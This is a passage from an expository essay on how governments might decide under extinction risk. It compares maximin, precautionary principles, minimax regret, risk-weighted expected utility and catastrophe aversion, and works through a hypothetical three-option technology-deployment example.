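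The calculation is rough. The planners may have valued lives more highly than the average cost suggests if the first dollars spent on asteroid defence did much more good than the last, or if the programme succeeded better than they expected. But Chevalier thinks spending is probably still low by the standards the government applies to other dangers. The public does not seem to oppose asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of American adults said NASA should not work on it.

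One possible explanation is that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, although many philosophers expect them to regard it as worse. Another is that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on governments to spend more. Countries can also rely on one another's efforts, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier thinks this problem may be worse for AI. A country that restricts its AI development gives up income immediately, and other countries may respond by taking greater risks.

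## Protecting against the worst case: maximin and the precautionary principle

Jones's and Bostrom's models need an estimate of the chance of extinction. A government that trusts no such estimate can still follow maximin and choose the option with the least bad worst case. If w(c, s) is the value of option c in state s, the rule is

max over c of [ min over s of w(c, s) ]

The statistician Abraham Wald made the maximin rule part of decision theory in the 1940s, in work on how to act on sample data. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that Wald judged each way of using the data by its average result over repeated samples. Wald put no probabilities on the possible states of the world, and instead compared these average results in the worst state for each method.

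A chooser can apply maximin knowing only which of any two outcomes is worse, not by how much. In the three-option example, a government could decide to forgo the technology knowing only that extinction is worse than a poorer future. Ignoring how much worse one outcome is than another is also the rule's main weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 in one state and 6 in another with an option worth 15 and 5. Someone who follows maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

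### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He defended the rule only for certain choices. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the three conditions that Rawls thought made it reasonable: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three held to the highest degree.

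The three-option example meets only the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The government knows the probabilities, and the 60 points between forgoing the technology and the best outcome are a lot to give up. Suppose instead that nobody knew the probabilities and that forgoing the technology were worth 95. Deploying it could then gain at most 5 points and could lose 95, so forgoing it would be an easy choice. Forgoing it would also have the higher expected value for anyone who put the chance of extinction above 5 per cent.

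Critics therefore say that the conditions make maximin trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they hardly need a theory to see that they should. Sunstein accepts this and adds that real disputes are rarely so easy, because removing the danger usually means giving up something people care about. The harder question is whether to follow maximin when Rawls's condition about small gains isn't met.

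### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a rule for public policy. He begins with a choice between two options. The first leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the second leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second option seems sensible. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might well choose the first.

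Under Gardiner's "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle", policymakers should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold and the outcomes considered are realistic. Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy could reportedly manage the cost of stabilising emissions. On this account, people who disagree about climate policy can accept the same principle but disagree about whether its conditions hold.

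Requiring threats to be realistic helps avoid basing policy on imaginary disasters, but it may also make probabilities necessary again. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that policymakers cannot set a threshold for realistic threats without numerical probabilities. A 0.01 per cent risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable when a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He says that anyone who has those probabilities might as well use them to weigh costs against benefits.

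This objection is strongest for threats close to the threshold. People can be sure that dropping a pencil will not end the world even if they cannot tell whether the risk from a new technology is 4 per cent or 15 per cent. Sorting threats into credible and incredible takes less knowledge than calculating an expected value, but it still requires a judgement about probability. Two governments with different thresholds could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same remote danger.

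### Weak and strong precautionary principles

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it exists. Its supporters often point to asbestos. Governments did little to restrict it until researchers had established the link to lung disease, and by then many people had breathed it in. Some official documents state the principle much more strongly than others.

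The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much to do. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

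In the three-option example, a government that followed the Rio version could not skip testing merely because the danger was unproven, if testing was worth its cost. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that the technology was safe. If no test could rule out an unfixable danger, the developer might never be able to show this, and a delay for testing could become a permanent ban.

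Sunstein suggests that maximin might lead to a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which would apply only to potentially horrific risks but might call for elaborate steps against them. He also mentions more modest forms of the principle, in which governments are more averse to catastrophes than to other losses only up to a point. These forms would allow a large enough benefit to justify a small enough risk, which maximin never does.

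Gardiner placed his principle in the middle of a range from weak to strong precautionary principles. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to him, denies that this range exists. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. If that is right, no single formula describes what careful people do, and maximin is at best one of their methods.

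### Can a remote disaster outweigh everything else?

The best-known attack on maximin came from Harsanyi, whose aggregation theorem supports adding up expected utilities. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) argues that the rule leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker must stay at home, however unlikely a crash is.

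Phillips-Robins gives a similar case from regulation. A new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would affect millions of people. A regulator who follows maximin must reject the drug. Yet even if the problem would harm 5 million people, the expected number harmed is only 50.

Economists often express this objection by saying that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks they are wrong about the cases Rawls had in mind. The New Yorker knows that crashes are rare, and the regulator has an expert estimate, so neither meets the condition that probabilities be missing. Someone with no idea of the odds cannot be overweighting a remote disaster, because they do not know that it is remote. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force when people know a range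 of probabilities. Someone who knows that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent knows that it is small. His defence therefore requires that probabilities can be missing, which Phillips-Robins denies.

One can also answer Harsanyi without relying on ignorance of the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are precise. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. A risk-avoidant New Yorker could give a crash extra weight and still take the flight, because risk-avoidance does not require considering only the worst outcome.

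### Sunstein's three problems

Sunstein's own objections concern what precautions do. They may cost a great deal, remove large benefits or create uncertain risks of their own.

A government that followed maximin on climate change would immediately spend heavily to cut emissions. Sunstein expects this to make energy much more expensive and probably to increase unemployment and poverty, so he thinks people would probably care about what they gave up. Costs also add up across threats. He imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser hazards, some with a 90 per cent chance of doing extreme harm. If removing one catastrophic hazard used up its budget, the society would have nothing left to spend on the lesser ones. Maximin would not even justify removing that one hazard, because the worst case would stay the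 same until the society had removed every catastrophic hazard.

Precautions may remove very large benefits. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a net gain of $2 billion a year to a net loss of $10 million, compared with banning it. Under maximin, a government would ban it to avoid a loss that would be trivial for a large country. Sunstein thinks that maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, may be more sensible in such a case. He also notes that aggressive regulation of genetically modified food might have deprived very poor people of cheap nutrition.

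Sunstein now considers one of Gardiner's two main examples, genetically modified crops, badly out of date. He thinks the same of the philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 application of maximin to nuclear power. Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as no more than "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what hidden judgement of probability lay behind those words. Elster's argument for acting without probabilities relied on a forecast about the alternatives to nuclear power that turned out to be wrong.

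Precautions may also create dangers as serious as those they prevent. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or provoke one. AI might produce cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A principle of avoiding catastrophes is of little help to governments when both acting and not acting could lead to one.

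Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable for AI, as he does for pandemics and climate change, when nobody can put a probability on a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". But he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and he thinks no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. His position falls well short of maximin, because a government could take strong measures that left some chance of catastrophe, and it would have to judge for itself how strong they should be.

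Sunstein finds indirect support for a compromise in experiments on how people want to distribute goods. Most participants rejected both maximising average welfare and Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off. They preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. A government could treat catastrophe similarly by ruling out options that fall below some floor and maximising expected value among the rest. For extinction, however, the floor would have to be a limit on its probability, since hardly any option can guarantee survival.

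### When every option could end in extinction

Maximin favours forgoing the technology in the three-option example only because the table leaves out every other threat. Suppose there is a fourth state, in which a pandemic or a nuclear war kills everyone whatever the government does. All three options then have a worst case of 0, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer any of them, however unlikely the fourth state is.

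This is the usual situation with existential threats, as Bostrom pointed out in comparing maximin with maxipok. An option's worst case is better than extinction only if the option also protects humanity against every other threat, including whatever other countries decide to build. Phillips-Robins finds the same difficulty within a single threat, since many policies would make a disastrous pandemic less likely but none would make it impossible.

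A government can reasonably ignore a disaster that would happen under every option, but the technology may itself affect the other threats. If it could prevent a pandemic, then the worst case of forgoing it is extinction, which the government cannot ignore. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude only the most remote dangers, not nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

Another possible repair is to break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Suppose the technology would prevent the disaster in the fourth state, whether the government deployed it now or after testing. Across the four states, delaying then gives 0, 92, 92 and 92, while forgoing gives 40, 40, 40 and 0. Both have a worst outcome of 0, but the second-worst is 92 for delaying and 40 for forgoing, so the government delays. But if its advisers divide the unfixable danger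 into two states, one where it kills quickly and one where it kills slowly, delaying has two zeros and forgoing still has one. The government then switches to forgoing the technology, only because the table has an extra column.

Comparing the probability of extinction under each option would avoid this problem, but a government that can make that comparison no longer needs a rule that works without probabilities.

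### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule that uses no probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is how much less valuable it is than the best available option in that state. The chooser takes the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

| Option | Regret if the danger is unfixable | Regret if testing would fix the danger | Regret if there is no danger | Largest regret |
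|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 40 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Delay and test | 40 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Forgo | 0 | 52 | 60 | 60 |

If the danger is unfixable, for example, forgoing the technology is the best option, with a value of 40. Deploying and delaying both give 0, so each has a regret of 40. Delaying has the lowest maximum regret, so the government delays. It would not do so under expected value or maximin. Adding a state in which everyone dies whatever the government does would not change this result, because every option has zero regret in that state.

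Unlike maximin, minimax regret requires the chooser to know how much better one outcome is than another. If forgoing the technology were worth more than 50 instead of 40, its largest regret would be smaller than that of delay, and the government would forgo it.

Supporters of precaution disagree about which of the two rules expresses it better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The treatment might work, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. If people treat the lake, their largest regret is 5, from harming the animals for nothing. If they do not, it is 7, from losing a lake that they could have saved.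 Minimax regret favours treatment. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because treatment could end with both a dead lake and harmed animals, a total of −17, while the worst outcome without treatment is −12.

Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke defended minimax regret in 1993 because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Their view fits existential threats better in one respect, because when extinction is possible under every option, a government still needs a reason to choose the one that could save humanity.

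Minimax regret can also lead people to divide their efforts. Manski considers a planner who must choose between two medical treatments and knows only the range in which each one's average benefit lies. Suppose treatment A is worth between 30 and 50 per patient, and treatment B between 10 and 90. Under maximin, everyone gets A. If everyone must have the same treatment, minimax regret favours B, which has a largest regret of 40, compared with 60 for A. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret favours giving B to 60 per cent of them and A to the rest, which cuts the largest regret to 24. Splitting limits the harm from either mistake. But if even a small deployment of a technology that might kill everyone carries the full danger, a government cannot protect itself by deploying it on a small scale.

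### How an irrelevant option can change the choice

Regret depends on which options are available, and this causes the rule's best-known defect. Suppose engineers offer the government a substitute technology that uses the physical effect that makes the original dangerous. The substitute is worth 70 if the danger can't be fixed and 10 otherwise.

| Option | Regret if the danger is unfixable | Regret if testing would fix the danger | Regret if there is no danger | Largest regret |
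|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 70 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Delay and test | 70 | 0 | 8 | 70 |
| Forgo | 30 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| Substitute | 0 | 82 | 90 | 90 |

The government rejects the substitute, whose largest regret is 90. Yet the offer makes the government switch from delaying the original technology to forgoing it, although the outcomes of both have not changed. Anyone who controls the list of options could therefore influence the choice by adding proposals that nobody intends to adopt. Expected value and maximin do not have this defect, since each option's score depends only on its own outcomes.

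A defender of the rule can say that the substitute is relevant because, if the danger turns out to be unfixable, the government will have missed a chance to reach 70. But then the government can't trust its calculation until it has considered every option it might have had, including ones no one has thought of yet.

Harsanyi's objection applies to minimax regret too. We can add to the original three options a state in which an asteroid arrives during the testing period and only the deployed technology can stop it. Deploying is worth 100 in that state and the other options are worth 0. Delaying and forgoing then each have a largest regret of 100, compared with 92 for deploying, so a government following minimax regret deploys at once. It does so even if the chance of the asteroid is one in a billion, and even though deploying carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

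### Testing a worst-case argument

Sunstein decides whether to use maximin by asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Sunstein compares an option that could be worth anything from −5 to 10 with one that could be worth anything from −6 to 15. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, there is little reason to follow maximin, but if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is far more attractive.

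For existential threats, the test must also include Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic and account for tied worst cases. Worst-case reasoning is justified when the probabilities are too unreliable to guide the choice and one option avoids a realistic catastrophe that the others allow, gives up little in return, and brings no comparable danger of its own. Studying a harmless virus instead of one that could start a pandemic might pass this test if a laboratory could learn almost as much from it. In the three-option example, forgoing the technology fails because it gives up too much. Delay gives up only 8 points but also fails, because an unfixable danger would still kill everyone.

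Some worst-case arguments go wrong by examining only one option. For example, someone might argue that governments should ban AI because it could kill everyone, without asking what could happen under a ban. Someone else might object that a ban could leave humanity defenceless against a pandemic, without asking what the AI could do. *The Precautionary Principle*, a paper on public decision-making (not the paper of the same name by Taleb and colleagues), treats the principle as guidance for setting out a decision. On this view, people should compare each act with its feasible alternatives and include all the possible outcomes, even those that science cannot yet confirm.

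People can also hold different options to different standards of evidence. Someone may accept a disaster from a new technology as realistic because a few experts fear it, but demand proof before considering a disaster that the technology might prevent. Another warning sign is a claim that a measure eliminates the worst case when it only makes that case less likely. If one country bans a technology that others keep developing, extinction remains possible, and the ban's supporters need to show how much it reduces the risk.

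## Giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability

If extinction has a 4 per cent chance, a government that maximises expected value gives it 4 per cent of the weight in its decision, while one that follows maximin considers only extinction. Many people want to do something in between, and their choices between gambles show this even when only money is at stake.

### The Allais choices

Suppose someone will draw one ticket from a hundred. You choose between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

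| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Maurice Allais published these choices in 1953. Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes how they might reason. A and B will both probably pay nothing, and A offers a far bigger prize at only slightly worse odds. D, however, guarantees a million, and C's chance of five million does not make up for its risk of paying nothing.

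In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed sets out the gambles by ticket number, as in the table, which makes the conflict with the independence axiom easy to see. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. Someone who obeys independence ignores those 89 tickets, and so must choose either A and C or B and D.

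No utility function can fit the common pattern. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring A to B then requires

0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m)

Preferring D to C requires u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m), which simplifies to

0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m)

Both can't be true, however much or little anyone cares about the extra four million.

A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the common choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Someone who redescribes the outcomes might say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret. The two outcomes would then have different utilities, and the contradiction would disappear.

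### Risk-weighted expected utility

In Buchak's replacement, risk-weighted expected utility, a chooser first ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. The score starts from the worst outcome. Each improvement on it then counts according to a function R of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + R(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + R(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

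R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R(p) never falls as the probability p rises. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, improvements that happen only in the luckiest cases get less weight than their probability, and the worst outcomes get more.

This allows for the Allais choices. Let R(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Gamble A scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and B scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.012, so A is better. Gamble C scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990, and D scores 1, so D is better. With the same utilities, someone who maximised expected utility would prefer C to D, by 1.09 to 1.

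Buchak argues that a decision depends on more than utilities (how much people want various things) and probabilities (how likely each act is to bring them about). People must also decide how far to risk something worse for a chance of something better. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of someone choosing between law school, with a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 either way. Music has the higher expected utility, at 1 compared with 0.99. But if the chance of success is weighted by R(p) = p², law scores 0.98 and music 0.1, and success as a musician would have to be worth more than 98 to justify the risk. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, but would call it unreasonable to avoid music if the chance of success were 98 per cent.

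### Why curvature is not enough

A curved utility function can also make people refuse gambles, but for a different reason. Buchak imagines two people who both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so her utility function is curved. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first but doesn't want to risk going home with nothing, so explaining his choice by curvature would misdescribe his reasons.

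The mistake has consequences for larger bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. A utility function curved enough to explain the first refusal makes large winnings almost worthless. A bettor who values every dollar equally and has R(p) = p^1.5 also turns down the small bet, but accepts the large one if the prize is more than about $1,830.

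This distinction affects the values in the three-option table. Suppose a government valued forgoing the technology at 40 because it was indifferent between that future and a 40 per cent chance of the best one. If its R(p) = p^1.5, that chance is worth only about 25 to it, so the table should list 25. Keeping the 40 and then applying R would mix two ways of measuring value.

### How much caution changes the decision

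Suppose the values in the table are utilities that don't include any caution about risk, and that R(p) = p^k, where a higher k means more caution. Extinction has a value of 0, so deploying now scores 100 × 0.90^k, delaying scores 92 × 0.96^k, and forgoing the technology always scores 40.

| k | Value of an even chance of 100 or 0 | Deploy now | Delay and test | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 50 | 90 | 88.3 | 40 |
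| 1.5 | 35 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 59.0 | 75.0 | 40 |
| 25 | almost 0 | 7.2 | 33.2 | 40 |

The government switches from deploying to delaying when k reaches about 1.29. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a k of 1.5 as only moderately cautious. Someone with that attitude who is choosing between birdwatching trips treats an 80 per cent chance of seeing 100 new species as worth about 72 for certain, and a 10 per cent chance as worth about 3. (Pettigrew's own conclusion about extinction depends on including futures that are worse than extinction, which the three-option table leaves out.)

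At k = 1.5, delay ranks first by only about one point, and deploying would rank first if successful testing led to an outcome worth 90 instead of 92. Forgoing the technology ranks first only when k is above about 20, and someone that cautious would value a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 at no more than 12. As k increases without limit, the ranking approaches that of maximin, but people would have to be extraordinarily cautious to rank the options that way.

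This family of functions also caps the weight on a small probability of extinction at k times that probability. At k = 1.5, the 10 per cent chance of extinction from deploying gets a weight of 14.6 per cent, and the 4 per cent chance from delaying gets 5.9 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction was six times the superforecasters', so for anyone with a k below 6, choosing which group to believe could matter more than choosing how cautious to be.

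The rule also affects how much a reduction in risk is worth. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, notes that under expected utility theory, cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to zero is worth as much as cutting it from 51 per cent to 50, and asks whether that is right. At k = 1.5, removing the last percentage point is worth about 1.4 times as much as going from 51 to 50. This preference for certainty also explains the choice of D over C. An awkward consequence is that a cautious society facing a high risk of extinction has less reason to reduce that risk by a percentage point than a cautious society that is nearly safe.

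Buchak proposes risk weighting as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle. In a simple model of climate policy, strict limits on emissions lower the chance of drastic climate change, while lax limits make people better off if no drastic change happens. Both policies are equally bad if it does happen, so maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives no reason to choose between them. People who use risk weighting can favour the strict policy, but would switch to the lax one if strict limits made them sufficiently worse off. The rule does not determine what k should be, though, and a government also has to decide whose attitude to risk to use when its choice affects other people.

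### Averaging the worst cases

Financial risk managers often look instead at only the bad end of the distribution. The worst-tail average, which they call conditional value at risk, is the mean outcome within the worst few per cent of cases. For delay, the worst 10 per cent consists of the 4 per cent of cases that end in extinction and another 6 per cent worth 92 each, so the average is 0.06 × 92 / 0.10 = 55.2.

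| Cases averaged | Deploy now | Delay and test | Forgo | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 88.3 | 40 | Deploy now |
| Worst 10% | 0 | 55.2 | 40 | Delay and test |
| Worst 5% | 0 | 18.4 | 40 | Forgo |

The decision depends on the cut-off, and nothing in the problem determines what the cut-off should be. Forgoing the technology is best if the cut-off is below about 7 per cent, delay is best between about 7 and 79 per cent, and deployment is best above that. An official who wanted a particular answer could choose a cut-off that produces it.

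The worst-tail average is a special case of risk weighting, in which R is zero up to a certain probability and then rises in a straight line to 1. Outcomes better than the cut-off therefore do not affect the score. If the government averages the worst 10 per cent of cases, deploying scores 0 even if success would be worth a million instead of 100. The score is also 0 whether the chance of extinction is 10 per cent or 60, so the government would have no reason to pay for a safety measure that reduced the chance from 60 to 10. With a smooth function such as p^1.5, every reduction in the chance of extinction raises the score.

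Value at risk, an older measure, has the worse defect of ignoring extinction if its probability is low enough. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, defines value at risk as the highest value that an option reaches with at least a chosen probability. At 90 per cent, deploying now scores 100, because the 10 per cent chance of extinction falls just outside the cases that count. At 95 per cent, deploying scores 0 and delay scores 92. At 97 per cent, delay also scores 0, and forgoing the technology is best. Simeone proves that maximising value at risk amounts to following maximin after setting aside a group of states whose total probability is within the permitted limit. An investor who can recover from a bad year may be able to tolerate the losses in those states, but for a government they could include extinction.

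### When everyone dies together

People may also give extinction extra weight because of how the deaths are distributed. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. Their example is putting the US president and vice-president on separate planes. Suppose each flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing. If the two leaders fly together, the chance that both die is 1 per cent. If they fly separately, the chance that exactly one dies is 1.98 per cent and the chance that both die is 0.01 per cent. Expected deaths are 0.02 either way, but separate flights make it 100 times less likely that neither leader is left to govern.

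Yet the economist Thomas Schelling thought that if a family of four had to fly and knew that one of four planes was defective, they should all take the same plane. Each person's risk is the same however the family splits up, but flying together almost eliminates the chance that some of them will have to mourn the others.

Risk weighting can produce catastrophe aversion even if every life counts equally. Suppose the value of an outcome is the share of humanity that survives. A one in 1,000 chance that everyone dies has the same expected deaths as the certain death of one person in 1,000. At k = 1.5, however, the extinction risk counts as a loss of about 0.15 per cent of humanity and the certain deaths as a loss of 0.1 per cent, so the extinction risk is about 50 per cent worse. Harsanyi's theorem rules out this difference when people care only about their own survival.

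A catastrophe-averse planner may have to treat people unequally. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob, who would be very hard to replace. One policy will certainly kill Ann. Another is fairer, giving each doctor an independent 50 per cent chance of dying, but it creates a 25 per cent chance that the village loses both. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that if people's risks are independent and the expected number of deaths is fixed, making the risks more equal always makes the distribution of deaths more spread out.

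In one experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave every islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or leave half with a 5 per cent chance and half with 15 per cent. All but one chose equal shares, although the unequal division makes a very large number of deaths slightly less likely.

In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's assumption of independence limits how far his result applies to real catastrophes, and they extend the analysis to linked risks. An extinction risk is the extreme case of a linked risk. Everyone already has the same chance of dying from it, so replacing it with equal, independent risks would reduce the chance of a catastrophe without distributing the risk of death less fairly. The results would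 still be somewhat unfair, since some people would die and others would not.

Surveys give catastrophe aversion little support. In most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review, people preferred the more catastrophic option. In a survey of 222 people about safety on the London Underground, only 20 per cent thought that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. People may find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, or may dislike choosing a policy that is certain to kill someone. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. Asked about a disease that threatened 600 people, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain when the results were described as lives saved, but 78 per cent preferred to gamble when the same results were described as deaths.

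These findings are weak evidence about extinction because most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and society would have carried on whatever the respondents chose. Anyone who already counts the loss of later generations as part of the harm of extinction also needs a separate reason to add weight for the deaths happening together.

### Plans that people want to abandon

Risk weighting violates the independence axiom, so it can lead to the inconsistent plans that the axiom's defenders warn about. This happens in the choice between C and D, with R(p) = p² and the same utilities as before, if you don't have to commit until the organiser has announced whether the ticket is one of the last 89. In advance, the best plan is to take the safe million, since D scores 1 and C scores 0.990. But if you learn that the ticket is between 1 and 11, you face a choice between a certain million,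 which still scores 1, and a 10 in 11 chance of five million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so you now prefer the gamble.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) compares two ways of handling a plan that the chooser may later want to abandon. Resolute choosers pick the best plan at the start and carry it out, even if they later prefer something else. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and plan around it, which can mean paying someone to hold them to the original plan. Some critics object that resolute choice makes people act against their own preferences, others that sophisticated choice makes people pay for something they could have had free by keeping to the plan. A government may find it especially hard to be resolute, because the officials who carry out a plan are often not the ones who made it.

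The problem does not arise in every case. In the three-option example, if the government learned that there is no unfixable danger, delaying would yield a certain 92 and deploying would score 90.8 at k = 1.5, so the government would still delay. With R(p) = p^k, ruling out a state never changes the ranking of two options if both would have led to an outcome worth 0 in that state and no possible outcome is worse. The problem arises in the Allais choices because the outcome that C and D share is a million dollars, well above the worst outcome.

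### Do many gambles cancel the caution?

A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of an overall loss. Risk weighting can explain both answers. If every dollar counts equally and R(p) = p², a single bet scores −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, but a series of three scores above zero, and a series of a hundred is worth as much as a certain gain of more than $4,000.

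Thoma bases an objection to the theory on this apparent success. People face risky choices throughout their lives, from investing their savings to deciding where to have lunch. If they should consider those choices together, as resolute choosers do, they should accept nearly every small gamble with a positive expected value, which is what expected utility theory recommends. If they may consider each choice alone, they can stay cautious, but then what the theory recommends depends on how they happen to group their choices. Thoma concludes that the theory either offers no real alternative to expected utility or fails to describe a steady attitude to risk.

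*Can risk aversion survive the long run?* proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another and the risk function R has no sudden jumps, a cautious chooser will also prefer that option when the choice is repeated independently enough times. The later choices can differ from the first, as long as there are enough of them and they are risky enough. The number needed can be very large. Wilkinson compares a charity that will certainly cure one person of blindness with another that has a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. He says that 11 repetitions are enough when R(p) = p², but his formula gives roughly 320,000. After 11 donations, the risky charity scores only about 1.1 and the safe one 11. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, because nobody makes 320,000 donations.

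Wilkinson also shows that, for any given number of later gambles, the two theories will still differ on a choice with high enough stakes, such as a political leader's decision whether to start a war. Thoma's objection is strongest for everyday risks, and Wilkinson answers that a moral theory matters most in the rare cases where the stakes are enormous. Buchak likewise expects attitudes to risk to make the most difference in one-time choices whose worst outcomes are far worse than the rest.

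### Why extinction is different

Thoma's argument, like the long-run defence of expected value, depends on later gains making up for earlier losses, which is impossible after extinction. Suppose a government faces two technologies like the one in the three-option example, one after the other, and extinction at either stage leaves nothing of value. Deploying each immediately has an expected value of 0.90² × 200 = 162, and delaying both has 0.96² × 184 = 169.6. A government that maximised expected value would deploy a single technology immediately, but would delay both if it knew there would be two. Repetition therefore makes even a risk-neutral government more cautious in this case, although it makes a cautious person bolder in Samuelson's series.

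The argument might still apply to extinction in another way. Wilkinson's results require only that the chooser be uncertain about other things whose value adds to the outcome and does not depend on the choice. Someone who cared about the total value in the universe, and was hugely uncertain how much of it existed far from Earth, would have uncertainty of this kind that human extinction could not remove. If that uncertainty were large enough, a moderately cautious person would choose almost as expected value recommends. Most people who worry about extinction are thinking of humanity's own future, so they have no such background uncertainty.

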